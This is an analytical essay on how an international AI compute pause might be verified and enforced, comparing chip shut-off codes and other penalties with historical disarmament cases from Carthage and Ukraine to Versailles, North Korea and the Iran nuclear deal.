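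Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but sees several disadvantages. One is that governments can't make researchers forget an algorithm, though they can destroy a data centre. He also thinks existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI system than on larger versions of familiar ones. Extra compute would let developers choose safer designs, such as systems whose written reasoning people can check, even if those designs were ten times less efficient.

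Forethought says it doesn't know which approach is safer. Its best argument for a freeze is that it is easier to reverse. Governments can add new chips later, but after years of building they would have to scrap valuable property to undo it. In Gan's model, growing compute shortens the response window even when nobody cheats, which also supports a freeze. An initial agreement should therefore probably limit new chips until the parties have shown that they can switch them off.

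### Comparing the designs

The table compares the ways of punishing a violator. The entries are judgments, because nobody has tried most of these designs.

| Means of punishment | Speed | Can the parties undo it? | Risk of misuse | Effect on leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting training | Weeks or months | They can pause again but can't unlearn what they discovered | Low | Favours whoever can restart faster |
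| Withholding shut-off codes | Minutes or hours, if the devices work | Yes, if the chips survive | High, because small shut-offs cost little | Favours the country that depends less on its new chips |
| Seizing data centres abroad, which then self-destruct | Hours or days | No, and rebuilding could take years | Low in minor disputes, high in a war | Leaves each country with its reserve and gives the hosts influence |
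| Sabotage without a treaty | Hours if prepared, otherwise unpredictable | Only if the damage is limited | High, because the attacker alone decides what counts as a threat | Favours the country with better spies and better-protected sites |
| Sanctions by a coalition, then disruption | Months for sanctions, less for an attack | Sanctions yes, an attack often not | Moderate, mostly towards smaller states | Strengthens the United States and China against everyone else |

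Restarting work is enough of a punishment if compute hardly grows and both countries can restart at about the same speed. If they intend to build many more chips, they need a faster punishment, and shut-off codes are the only design that is both quick and reversible. Putting data centres abroad is much harder politically, so it is worth considering mainly as a backup in case the codes fail.

The parties can test the codes before they depend on them. Each country could, for example, switch off 100 of the other's chips every month, chosen at random, and check whether they stopped. If the owner had tampered with 1 per cent of its chips, one test would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one tampered chip, and three tests about a 95 per cent chance. The tests wouldn't reveal a flaw that the owner was saving for a crisis, such as a way of forging the rival's messages. To guard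 against that, each side's engineers would have to examine the design before production began and take random chips apart afterwards.

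## Cases in which a party disarmed and the promise to it was broken

Rome destroyed Carthage three years after the Carthaginians handed over their weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine sent it nearly 2,000 nuclear warheads. The United States and Britain helped bomb Libya after persuading it to give up its weapons programmes. Opponents of disarmament cite all three cases, but the three governments gave up capabilities of very different value and received very different promises.

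### Carthage, 149 BC

Carthage had already disarmed once, giving up its elephants and all but ten of its warships after it lost its second war with Rome in 201 BC. The historian Appian adds (*The Punic Wars* 11) that Carthage had to pay Rome 250 talents a year for fifty years and never fight Massinissa, a neighbouring king allied with Rome.

Massinissa kept taking Carthaginian land. When Carthage fought back, it lost about 50,000 men and gave Rome an excuse for war. According to Appian's *Punic Wars 11-20*, Carthaginian envoys asked how they could atone, and the Senate answered that they must "make it right with the Roman people" but wouldn't say how.

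In 149 BC the Senate declared war and sent 80,000 infantry. Carthage then surrendered unconditionally. Polybius, in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*, explains that such a surrender gave Rome ownership of everything a people had, including their temples and tombs. The Senate replied that the Carthaginians could keep their freedom, laws, territory and property if they sent 300 sons of leading families as hostages within 30 days and obeyed any orders the consuls gave them.

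People in Carthage noticed that the reply didn't mention the city itself. A speaker named Mago Brettius told them that the time to ask about the city and the consuls' orders had been before they surrendered. The Carthaginians sent the hostages anyway. Polybius heard about the hostages on his way to join the consuls and went home because he thought the war was over.

The consuls next demanded every weapon in Carthage. The envoys objected that a rebel general was camped nearby with 20,000 men, and a consul promised to deal with him. Carthage handed over 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. The consul waited until then to order the population to move at least ten miles from the sea so that Rome could demolish the city.

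Appian says the Senate had secretly ordered this before the fleet sailed. He wrote about three centuries later and gave both sides long speeches, so his details deserve some suspicion. But Polybius, who lived through the war and disapproved of invented speeches, gives the same sequence of demands. He also says the Romans had decided on war and were looking for a respectable pretext.

Nobody could make Rome keep its promise. Carthage had no allies left and had given hostages without receiving any. The consul denied that Rome had broken its word, claiming that "Carthage" in the promise meant the people and not the buildings. Polybius reported that some Greeks thought Rome had won by deceit, while others argued that an unconditional surrender entitled Rome to impose any terms.

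The Carthaginians refused to leave and turned their temples into workshops, where they made 100 shields and 300 swords a day. At that rate they would have needed about five and a half years to replace shields for 200,000 men. They gained time because the consuls assumed they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked and were slow to attack. When the consuls did attack, the defenders drove them back from the walls several times, and Carthage held out until 146 BC.

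Keeping the weapons probably wouldn't have saved the city. The Carthaginians believed they couldn't defeat Rome and Massinissa together. Many Romans wanted to end the danger permanently, and still remembered the sixteen years Hannibal had spent ravaging Italy (Appian, *The Punic Wars* 27). Carthage had no way to assure them that a later generation wouldn't try again, which is the commitment problem from the stronger side's point of view. But Carthage held off Rome for three years with improvised weapons, so a fully armed city could have threatened an even longer war and might have obtained better terms.

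### What Ukraine gave up and what it received

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers were in Ukraine, according to *The Budapest Memorandum* (Cruise, 2026). Only Russia and the United States had more.

Ukraine had these weapons on its soil but couldn't fire the missiles. Under an agreement that former Soviet republics signed in December 1991, Russia's president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine and other republics for any nuclear launch (Факти ICTV, *Примарні гарантії в обмін на ядерну зброю*, 2026). This gave Ukraine a formal veto, but Moscow kept the launch codes, so a Russian president could have ignored it. Ukraine's parliament claimed ownership of the weapons in 1993, which Russia disputed. Ownership was worth money because the uranium in the warheads could be made into fuel for power stations.

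Ukraine might eventually have gained control of the warheads, since it had physical access to them and its engineers had built some of the missiles. But it would also have had to maintain them. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the memorandum, says most of the facilities for doing so were in Russia and would have been enormously expensive to replace. Averre, in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, also reports Pifer's view that NATO and the European Union would have been less welcoming to a nuclear Ukraine.

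Ukraine couldn't fire its nuclear weapons, but they gave it leverage because Washington and Moscow badly wanted them gone. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and receive reactor fuel in return. Euromaidan Press (2014) credits American involvement and more flexible American disarmament aid with bringing Ukraine into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that November. Ukraine could use the fuel and the aid regardless of what Russia did later.

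The promises came in the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994), signed on 5 December by Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States. The other three undertook to:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
3. refrain from economic coercion;
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, or faced a threat of it, involving nuclear weapons (the wording leaves unclear whether an attack without nuclear weapons counts);
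5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power;
6. consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

Most of this repeated what the three powers already owed Ukraine under international law, as Cruise points out. Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but none of the three would accept anything like an alliance. The Russian and Ukrainian texts used a word meaning "guarantees" where the English had "assurances", so Pifer had orders to get both delegations to confirm on record that the English meaning applied. When the Ukrainians asked what the United States would do if Russia broke its commitments, he told them "we're not sending the 82nd Airborne" but promised that the United States would do something. The governments never discussed the response in detail, because Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, accepted Ukraine's borders.

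### The invasions of 2014 and 2022

Russian troops seized Crimea in 2014, after protests had brought down Ukraine's pro-Russian president. Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister declined to attend the meeting in Paris. President Putin argued that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. The Security Council could not act because Russia could veto its resolutions. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

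Lawyers and commentators disagree about the memorandum's legal force. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* argues that the signatories didn't regard it as binding, partly because they made it "applicable upon signature" instead of bringing it "into force". But the UN treaty register lists 5 December 1994 as the date it entered into force (United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994)). Ukraine registered it only in October 2014, seven months after losing Crimea. A stronger legal claim would have helped Ukraine argue its case but wouldn't have given anyone the power to remove Russian troops.

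Britain and the United States largely did what they had promised. They tried to consult, took the matter to the Security Council, imposed sanctions on Russia and later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons. But the most important promise to Ukraine was Russia's, and no one had agreed to enforce it.

Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Newsweek that he couldn't have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin. But a government that gives up a weapon permanently can consider the risk of a hostile neighbour without predicting who will lead it. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a hostile government takes power in a neighbouring country, the chance of this happening at least once in twenty years is about 46 per cent.

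### Whether Ukraine should have kept the warheads

Ukraine gave up the possibility of building a working deterrent, but as the sceptics point out, it did not yet have one. Building one would have taken years, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before Ukraine succeeded.

Suppose the chance of an invasion over twenty years was 45 per cent without nuclear weapons and 5 per cent with a working arsenal. Suppose also that Ukraine had a 30 per cent chance of making the arsenal work. If Russia didn't attack during the attempt, the later risk would be

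*0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 45% = 33%*

Trying to keep the warheads would then have reduced the risk of invasion from 45 to 33 per cent. But if *v* is the chance that the attempt provoked an attack, the total risk becomes *v + (1 − v) × 33%*, which exceeds 45 per cent once *v* is above about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who says Ukraine should have kept the warheads has to assume that *v* was fairly low or that the chance of success was much higher than 30 per cent.

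The case for keeping some of the conventional hardware is stronger, because Ukraine could have flown the bombers with non-nuclear weapons. In 1999 it agreed to give Russia eleven of them, along with several hundred cruise missiles, to pay off gas debts. The transfer weakened Ukraine and strengthened Russia, the country most likely to attack it.

### The guarantees under discussion in 2026

Ukraine is now negotiating for the commitment it failed to get in 1994. In December 2025 American envoys offered a guarantee like NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. On 6 January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European countries supporting Ukraine, promised "politically and legally binding" guarantees that would start once a ceasefire took effect (Ukrinform's *Security guarantees for Ukraine*). Its plan included a multinational force with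 British and French troops, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Allies Pledge 'Robust' Security Guarantees After Russian War Ends* (2026).

The United States backed the plan at the summit but didn't formally join the declaration. European Pravda's *US commitment to aid Kyiv against renewed Russian aggression removed* (2026) reports that the final version dropped a reference to American support for the force if Russia attacked again.

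On 19 November 2026, President Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said in Berlin that Trump was open to an Article 5-like guarantee for Ukraine if it served American interests. Kushner admitted that the parties still had to work out monitoring and the consequences of a violation (Hindustan Times, *US envoy Kushner says Trump 'open' to NATO-style security guarantee for Ukraine*). He also said that any guarantee would have to go to Congress and would have to be unlikely ever to be used (Zoria, 2026, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*). A day after the Berlin meeting, Trump said he wouldn't discuss guarantees until there was a peace deal.

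By 30 November President Zelensky was calling the talks more concrete, but he hadn't yet seen written commitments to Ukraine's sovereignty and territory. American negotiators had ruled out sending troops or setting up bases (Kyiv Independent's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*).

Russia wants the rest of the Donbas, a limit on the size of Ukraine's army and a permanent bar on its joining NATO. Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) objects that Ukraine would have to accept a settlement before knowing how it would be protected. Settling first is especially dangerous if the settlement limits the army, because a guarantor that might not act is a poor substitute for Ukraine's own army. Ukraine should therefore refuse to shrink its army before the guarantee is in force, and be reluctant to shrink it much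 even then.

Copying NATO's Article 5 into a new agreement wouldn't oblige anyone to fight, because Article 5 lets each ally decide how to respond. Kuchma wants a new agreement to specify who would do what in each situation, which the 1994 agreement did not do.

### Libya, 2003 to 2011

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had spent nine months negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States.

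The nuclear programme was far from producing a bomb. Libya had bought most of it from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. It had about 20 complete centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and parts for around 200 more. It had ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type but hadn't received the rotors, which are among the hardest parts to make. Khan's network had also supplied drawings of a nuclear weapon. The chemical programme was more advanced, with about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and more than 3,000 empty bombs.

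In return, Britain and the United States promised better relations, though Washington did not promise to defend Gaddafi. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. By then Libya had little left to bargain with. In 2009 Libya held back its last shipment of highly enriched uranium for about a month, complaining that the rewards had been disappointing, then let it leave.

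Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi in February 2011. As his forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi in March, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and France, Britain and the United States began bombing. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October.

It is debatable whether anyone broke a promise. Britain and the United States had improved relations as agreed, and they intervened over a threat to civilians that nobody had discussed in 2003. But they went well beyond protecting Benghazi, and a government in Gaddafi's position would care more about the outcome than about whether the bombing violated the 2003 deal.

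Libya had no nuclear weapon when it gave up its program, and it seems doubtful that it could have built one by 2011. It had struggled for decades with equipment bought abroad, and the network that supplied it was collapsing. Its facilities would also have had to escape attack during those years. A finished weapon might have kept NATO out of the war, though it wouldn't have stopped the rebellion. Libya still had nearly half of its mustard gas, which didn't deter the intervention. But this is weak evidence about whether a nuclear weapon would have, because Libya had destroyed the bombs meant to deliver the gas.

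### What North Korea and Iran said they learned

Three days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said Washington had used promises of security to disarm the country before attacking it, and called this a form of American aggression. The same week, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said Gaddafi had handed his nuclear equipment to the West, and contrasted this with Iran's refusal to give up its own.

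These statements are weak evidence that the intervention in Libya changed either government's plans. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before the intervention, and Khamenei was defending a policy he already had. But the intervention did make later disarmament offers less persuasive. When the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials angrily threatened to abandon a planned summit.

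Ukraine may have a similar effect. According to the Khaleej Times commentary, Iranian politicians who want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty will cite a Ukrainian settlement without guarantees as a reason to do so. When a power breaks a promise to a disarmed state, other states therefore demand more in return for disarming, even from governments that had no part in the breach.

### States that disarmed and stayed safe

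People remember the cases of Carthage, Ukraine and Libya because they ended badly. South Africa and Kazakhstan also disarmed, and nobody has attacked either country since. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and opened its facilities to inspectors. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, and by 1995 it had sent them all to Russia.

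A list of betrayals can't show how dangerous disarmament is, because it leaves out the states that disarmed safely and doesn't show which victims would have been attacked anyway. Suppose that 50 states disarm and that ten of them have a stronger rival with a reason to attack. If the rivals attack five of those ten and nobody attacks the other 40, the rate of attack is 10 per cent overall but 50 per cent for the threatened states. If three of the ten rivals would have attacked even an armed opponent, disarming raised a threatened state's risk by 20 percentage points, from 30 to 50 per cent.

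The successful cases are also a biased sample, because governments are more willing to disarm when they feel safe. South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Its white government was also preparing for majority rule and may not have wanted its successors to inherit them. South Africa's experience is therefore weak evidence that a state with a powerful enemy on its border can safely disarm.

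| | Stronger power with a reason to attack | What the disarmed side still had | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage | Rome, which had already decided on war | City walls and craftsmen | Weeks |
| Ukraine | Russia, after its leadership and Ukraine's alignment changed | A conventional army, weak in 2014 | 19 years |
| Libya | Western governments, once the rebellion began | An army and some mustard gas | 7 years |
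| South Africa | None | Weapons-grade uranium, bomb experts and the region's strongest army | No attack |
| Kazakhstan | Possibly Russia, but the two governments stayed allies | An army and a defence pact with Russia | No attack |

Kazakhstan is the most useful comparison with Ukraine. It and Belarus received assurances identical to Ukraine's in separate memoranda signed in Budapest, according to Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, so the wording can't explain why Russia invaded Ukraine and not Kazakhstan. Like Ukraine, Kazakhstan has a long border with Russia and a large Russian minority, but its government stayed close to Moscow, while Ukraine's was turning towards the European Union. Russian troops entered Kazakhstan in January 2022 at its president's invitation to help suppress unrest, and left within about two weeks.

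Kazakhstan may have given Russia no reason to break its promise. If so, Kazakhstan's safety has depended partly on a foreign policy that Moscow can tolerate, which is a loss of bargaining power. The five cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to separate the effect of disarmament from the effect of having a dangerous neighbour.

### Capabilities that a party can't rebuild

The five cases support distinguishing capabilities that a government can rebuild from those it can't. They don't support a rule that governments should never disarm. South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs and still had the people who had made them, so it could have built more if its security had worsened. Carthage could make new swords, but not quickly enough. Ukraine had no practical way to replace its warheads once they were gone.

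How much a party gives up by disarming depends on whether it could rebuild within the warning time it can expect. A government that could restore a capability in one year, with two years' warning of a threat, gives up little by dismantling it. If it can never restore the capability, even twenty years' warning won't help. It then has to trust every future government on the other side, and should ask for compensation that doesn't depend on any of them. Ukraine received such compensation in the form of reactor fuel, though the fuel was worth little compared with what Ukraine later lost.

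The same reasoning applies to an AI pause, since a government can bring stored chips back into use much faster than it can rebuild a factory. But a government that has chips in its own data centres and needs its rival's codes to run them is in much the same position as Ukraine was with its missiles. It should value those chips by what it could do with them if the rival stopped cooperating.

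## Cases in which enforcement lapsed or a party withdrew

Germany, Japan, North Korea, Iran and Russia all accepted precise limits on their weapons or nuclear work, and later broke the agreements, left them or stopped admitting inspectors. Other governments usually knew roughly what was happening, but they were unwilling to respond or had few means left to do so.

### Germany after the First World War

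The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's army to 100,000 volunteers. It banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas, and dissolved the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, along Germany's western border, and were due to leave in three stages by 1935. The treaty's inspection articles, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let inspectors go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, at Germany's expense.

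Fred Tanner's chapter in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports 33,381 inspections in 39½ months, about 28 a day. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly six million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

The inspectors started late because the treaty took effect nearly seven months after Germany signed it (Burns and Urquidi, 1968, *Disarmament in Perspective*). By then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians, and nobody ever had a reliable count of the initial stock. The treaty also left "war material" undefined, even though nitrogen compounds could be made into fertiliser or gunpowder and much the same machines made sporting and military rifles.

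German officials obstructed searches too. According to a July 1925 report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, the keys to an office would go missing until the documents were gone. The inspectors paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they helped find, using money that Germany had to advance.

Even so, the inspectors seem to have uncovered every significant violation between 1920 and 1922. Burns and Urquidi cite later research in captured German documents that indicates this, but add that people who violate treaties may avoid writing it down. The inspectors had less success with what Germany did abroad. Its army tested tanks, aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go.

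The inspectors couldn't punish anyone themselves and had to ask their governments to act, but those governments disagreed. France wanted to occupy more German territory, while Britain preferred diplomatic pressure. When the Allies did agree, Germany gave way. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, and by the autumn Germany had met most of the terms.

In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, using what had been the Allies' best threat for enforcing German disarmament. The Germans responded with passive resistance, and disarmament inspections stopped for almost two years. That year the Allies also changed the voting rules of the inspectors' governing council. France had held four of the nine votes and needed only one ally for a majority. The new rules required unanimity, so Britain alone could block any action.

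A general inspection followed, with more than 2,000 visits over five months. It found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. The remaining cases included the survival of the General Staff, the training of irregular forces and factories that Germany hadn't converted to civilian work. Germany would need these to build a large army, so the percentage was a poor measure of the danger. The Allies responded by keeping their troops around Cologne past the January 1925 deadline. They could impose this punishment easily because the troops were already there.

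Over the next ten years the Allies exchanged their remaining means of enforcement for promises.

| Date | What the Allies gave up | What Germany promised | When the promise failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1926 | The occupation of the Cologne zone | To respect its western borders and keep troops out of the Rhineland (the Locarno treaties) | 1936 |
| January 1927 | The inspectors' right to go anywhere | To settle the last disputes over forts and war material, as a new member of the League of Nations | 1933, when it left the League |
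| June 1930 | The rest of the Rhineland, five years early | To pay reparations on a new schedule | 1931, when payments stopped in the Depression |
| June 1935 | The treaty's naval limits (Britain acted alone) | To keep its fleet at 35 per cent of Britain's | 1939 |

The Allies knew about the violations. Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the inspectorate, said the Allies withdrew it in return for the Locarno treaties. In December 1926, days before the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors, the Manchester Guardian reported that the German army had been making aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Marshal Foch of France, who oversaw the inspections, then certified that Germany had disarmed. Time's *Momentous Transition* said he knew this was untrue, but argued that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe.

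That view was defensible at the time. Tanner calculates that even with all its illegally trained reserves, the German army would have been smaller than France's active army, and it had no heavy weapons. The Allies had years to respond, but they made the mistake of giving up their means of telling when time was running out. The League could still order an investigation by majority vote, but it never did.

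The League also did not publish the inspectors' final report, which it received in July 1927. On 13 November 1933, with Hitler already in power, Anthony Eden told the House of Commons that the report was still in the League's archives (Hansard (1933)). A Belgian senator published parts of it days later. These described hidden arms, militarised police and new fortifications, according to Papers Past's *Germany’s Obligations*.

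Leaving the Rhineland early made some sense for the Allies, because the occupation was due to end in 1935 and early withdrawal was worth less as a concession each year. But in exchange they accepted a promise of payments, which lasted about a year, and they couldn't return without invading. In March 1935 Hitler openly announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, when the treaty allowed ten. A year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, and France took no military action.

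Verification had flaws at Versailles, but enforcement failed. Germany had more leverage after each exchange than before it.

Some Germans blamed the disarmament itself. Wilhelm Groener, a German general, argued in 1933 that abolishing conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups. Tanner thinks the political damage outweighed any gain in security, and blames the victors for never carrying out the general disarmament that the treaty anticipated. The victors' failure to disarm can't fully explain German rearmament, because German officers were secretly planning it from 1920, before anyone could know whether the others would disarm. But terms that look unfair also weaken the enforcer's resolve. Many British people had come to believe Germany deserved equal treatment, and few wanted to fight to keep it disarmed.

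### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that stopped most construction for ten years and limited the total tonnage of each country's large warships. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

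Japan had asked for seven tons to America's ten. American codebreakers read the instructions to its delegates and learned that Tokyo would accept six if the powers also froze their bases in the Pacific. The American delegates held out for six and got it. In return, the United States promised not to add fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. Japan and Britain made similar promises about some of their islands, but Japan's home bases and the American base in Hawaii were exempt.

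The ban on bases was probably worth more to Japan than the extra ships would have been. Suppose that a fleet loses a tenth of its fighting strength for every 1,000 nautical miles it sails from its base. The Philippines are about 4,800 nautical miles from Hawaii, so an American fleet with a strength of 10 would arrive with

*10 × 0.9^4.8 = 6.0*

Japan's fleet, with a strength of 6 and bases nearby, would match it. The loss rate is invented, but the calculation shows how a limit on bases can cancel an advantage in ships.

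Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, although it had signed a treaty at the Washington conference to respect China's territory. Secretary of State Henry Stimson wrote in 1932 that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines unfortified partly because of that promise. He hinted that the United States might reconsider these concessions. But fortifying the islands would have taken years, and his immediate response was to refuse to recognise the conquest.

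The treaty was only one reason for American weakness. Congress didn't authorise a navy of the full permitted size until 1934. In 1939, more than two years after the ban on fortifications expired, the House of Representatives refused to pay for harbour works at Guam. The United States may therefore have traded away a right it wouldn't have used.

Verification mostly worked while the Washington Naval Treaty lasted. The treaty provided for no inspections, but governments could count each other's battleships, and the known cheating was modest, such as cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. The treaty failed because Japanese politics changed. Officers who had always resented Japan's lower ratio forced out the admirals who defended it, and Japan demanded equality. When the United States and Britain refused, Japan gave the required two years' notice on 29 December 1934.

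Japan's two-year notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty gave its rivals time to plan, but a battleship took longer than that to build. In 1937 Japan began the Yamato, which was nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons, and hid its size so well that American intelligence badly underestimated it. Other governments therefore knew less about Japan's fleet after the treaty ended than they had while it was in force.

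Japan had more leverage in the western Pacific for a few years, but the United States could build far more ships once it decided to. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of America's in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. This was one reason they chose to attack in 1941, much as Fearon's model predicts for a state whose advantage is shrinking.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

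In the early 1990s, North Korea had a small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon and was building two much larger ones. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze work on all three reactors and on the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and it let inspectors monitor the freeze.

The United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to producing material for bombs, by a target date of 2003. It also agreed to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two governments agreed to move towards normal relations.

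The negotiators left the hardest steps until late. Before the key nuclear parts for the new reactors arrived, North Korea had to account for the plutonium it had already made. It would finish dismantling its old reactors only when the new ones were complete. Until then, it kept about 8,000 used fuel rods under seal, and the United States and its partners kept control of the new reactors, so each side could still respond if the other cheated.

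The exchange soon fell behind schedule. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing and were reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. The United States eased few sanctions before 2000. The consortium building the new reactors didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. When American analysts suspected a secret nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, the United States had to negotiate a visit. North Korea admitted American inspectors in 1999, after Washington promised food aid, and they found empty tunnels.

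In October 2002 American envoys accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, which can be used instead of plutonium to make a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted this, which North Korea denied. The inspectors at Yongbyon couldn't have found the programme because they had no access to other sites. The Framework's freeze covered only the plutonium plants, but North Korea had also promised to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment, so the complaint was well founded. American agencies later became less certain how far the work had advanced. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges.

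The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. In December, North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and then extracted plutonium from the rods, which held enough for about five bombs.

The CIA had estimated in November 2002 that an enrichment plant could yield enough uranium for at least two bombs a year, but not before about the middle of the decade. Washington's punishment for the enrichment program led to the end of the freeze on plutonium production, which could give North Korea bombs sooner. Delaying the reactors while continuing the oil shipments might have preserved the freeze for longer, though North Korea might have gone on enriching uranium. Harsher measures were risky because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and Washington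 was preparing to invade Iraq.

Verification worked at the sites it covered, and intelligence found at least part of what inspectors missed. Enforcement failed because the United States had no response that would hurt North Korea more than North Korea could hurt the United States. By 2003 North Korea had far more leverage than in 2002, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The agreement still had a lasting benefit. The two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them. A concession may outlast an agreement if the party that made it can't easily reverse it.

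### The Iran nuclear deal and snapback

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of this uranium in gas form. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The other parties lifted sanctions in return.

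Western negotiators expected Russia or China to veto any later attempt to restore the UN sanctions, so they reversed the vote:

1. Any state in the deal could notify the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to carry it out.
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passed, the earlier sanctions returned automatically.

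Under snapback, a veto could only help to bring the UN sanctions back, so the mechanism protected the Western powers against Russian or Chinese obstruction. But it could restore the sanctions only as a whole set, which made it poorly suited to small violations, and the right to use it expired on 18 October 2025.

The United States was the first government to stop carrying out the Iran nuclear deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Most large European companies left Iran, and European governments couldn't replace the trade Iran had lost.

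When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran had no equivalent of the snapback mechanism, which allowed the other parties to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Iran stayed within the deal's nuclear limits for another year, then exceeded them one at a time and said it would return to compliance if the other parties restored its benefits under the deal.

| Date | Iran's step | What the deal had required |
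|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on its stock and on enrichment | 300 kilograms, at no more than 3.67 per cent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 per cent | No more than 3.67 per cent |
| February 2021 | Ended the inspectors' extra rights of access | Wider access than ordinary nuclear safeguards provide |
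| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 per cent | No more than 3.67 per cent |

Each step Iran took put some pressure on the other parties without giving them an obvious reason to attack, like the small cuts in aid that Schelling recommended. But some of the effects lasted, because Iran's engineers would still have known how to run better centrifuges even if the country had shipped out the uranium.

In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback itself. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, most of them because Washington had left the deal. It had lost access to the enforcement clause by withdrawing.

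The threat of snapback also became weaker once the United States reimposed its own sanctions. Suppose that American sanctions cost Iran 20 a year and the UN sanctions would raise this to 23. While the United States kept its side of the deal, Iran risked losing 23 a year by cheating. Afterwards, it risked losing only 3 more. Iraq had been in much the same position in the 1990s.

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had breached its duties to inspectors. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed the main nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the expiry of snapback, their right to restore UN sanctions, if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The deadline forced them to act, because they would lose the right unless they started the 30-day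 process by 18 September. They started it on 28 August, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The clause worked as intended, but it didn't restore the limits. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions, and the Council couldn't force them to comply. Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. An AI agreement could copy the reversed vote, so that export controls would return unless both governments agreed to keep them lifted. That would prevent a deadlock from blocking the controls, but it wouldn't recover chips already sold.

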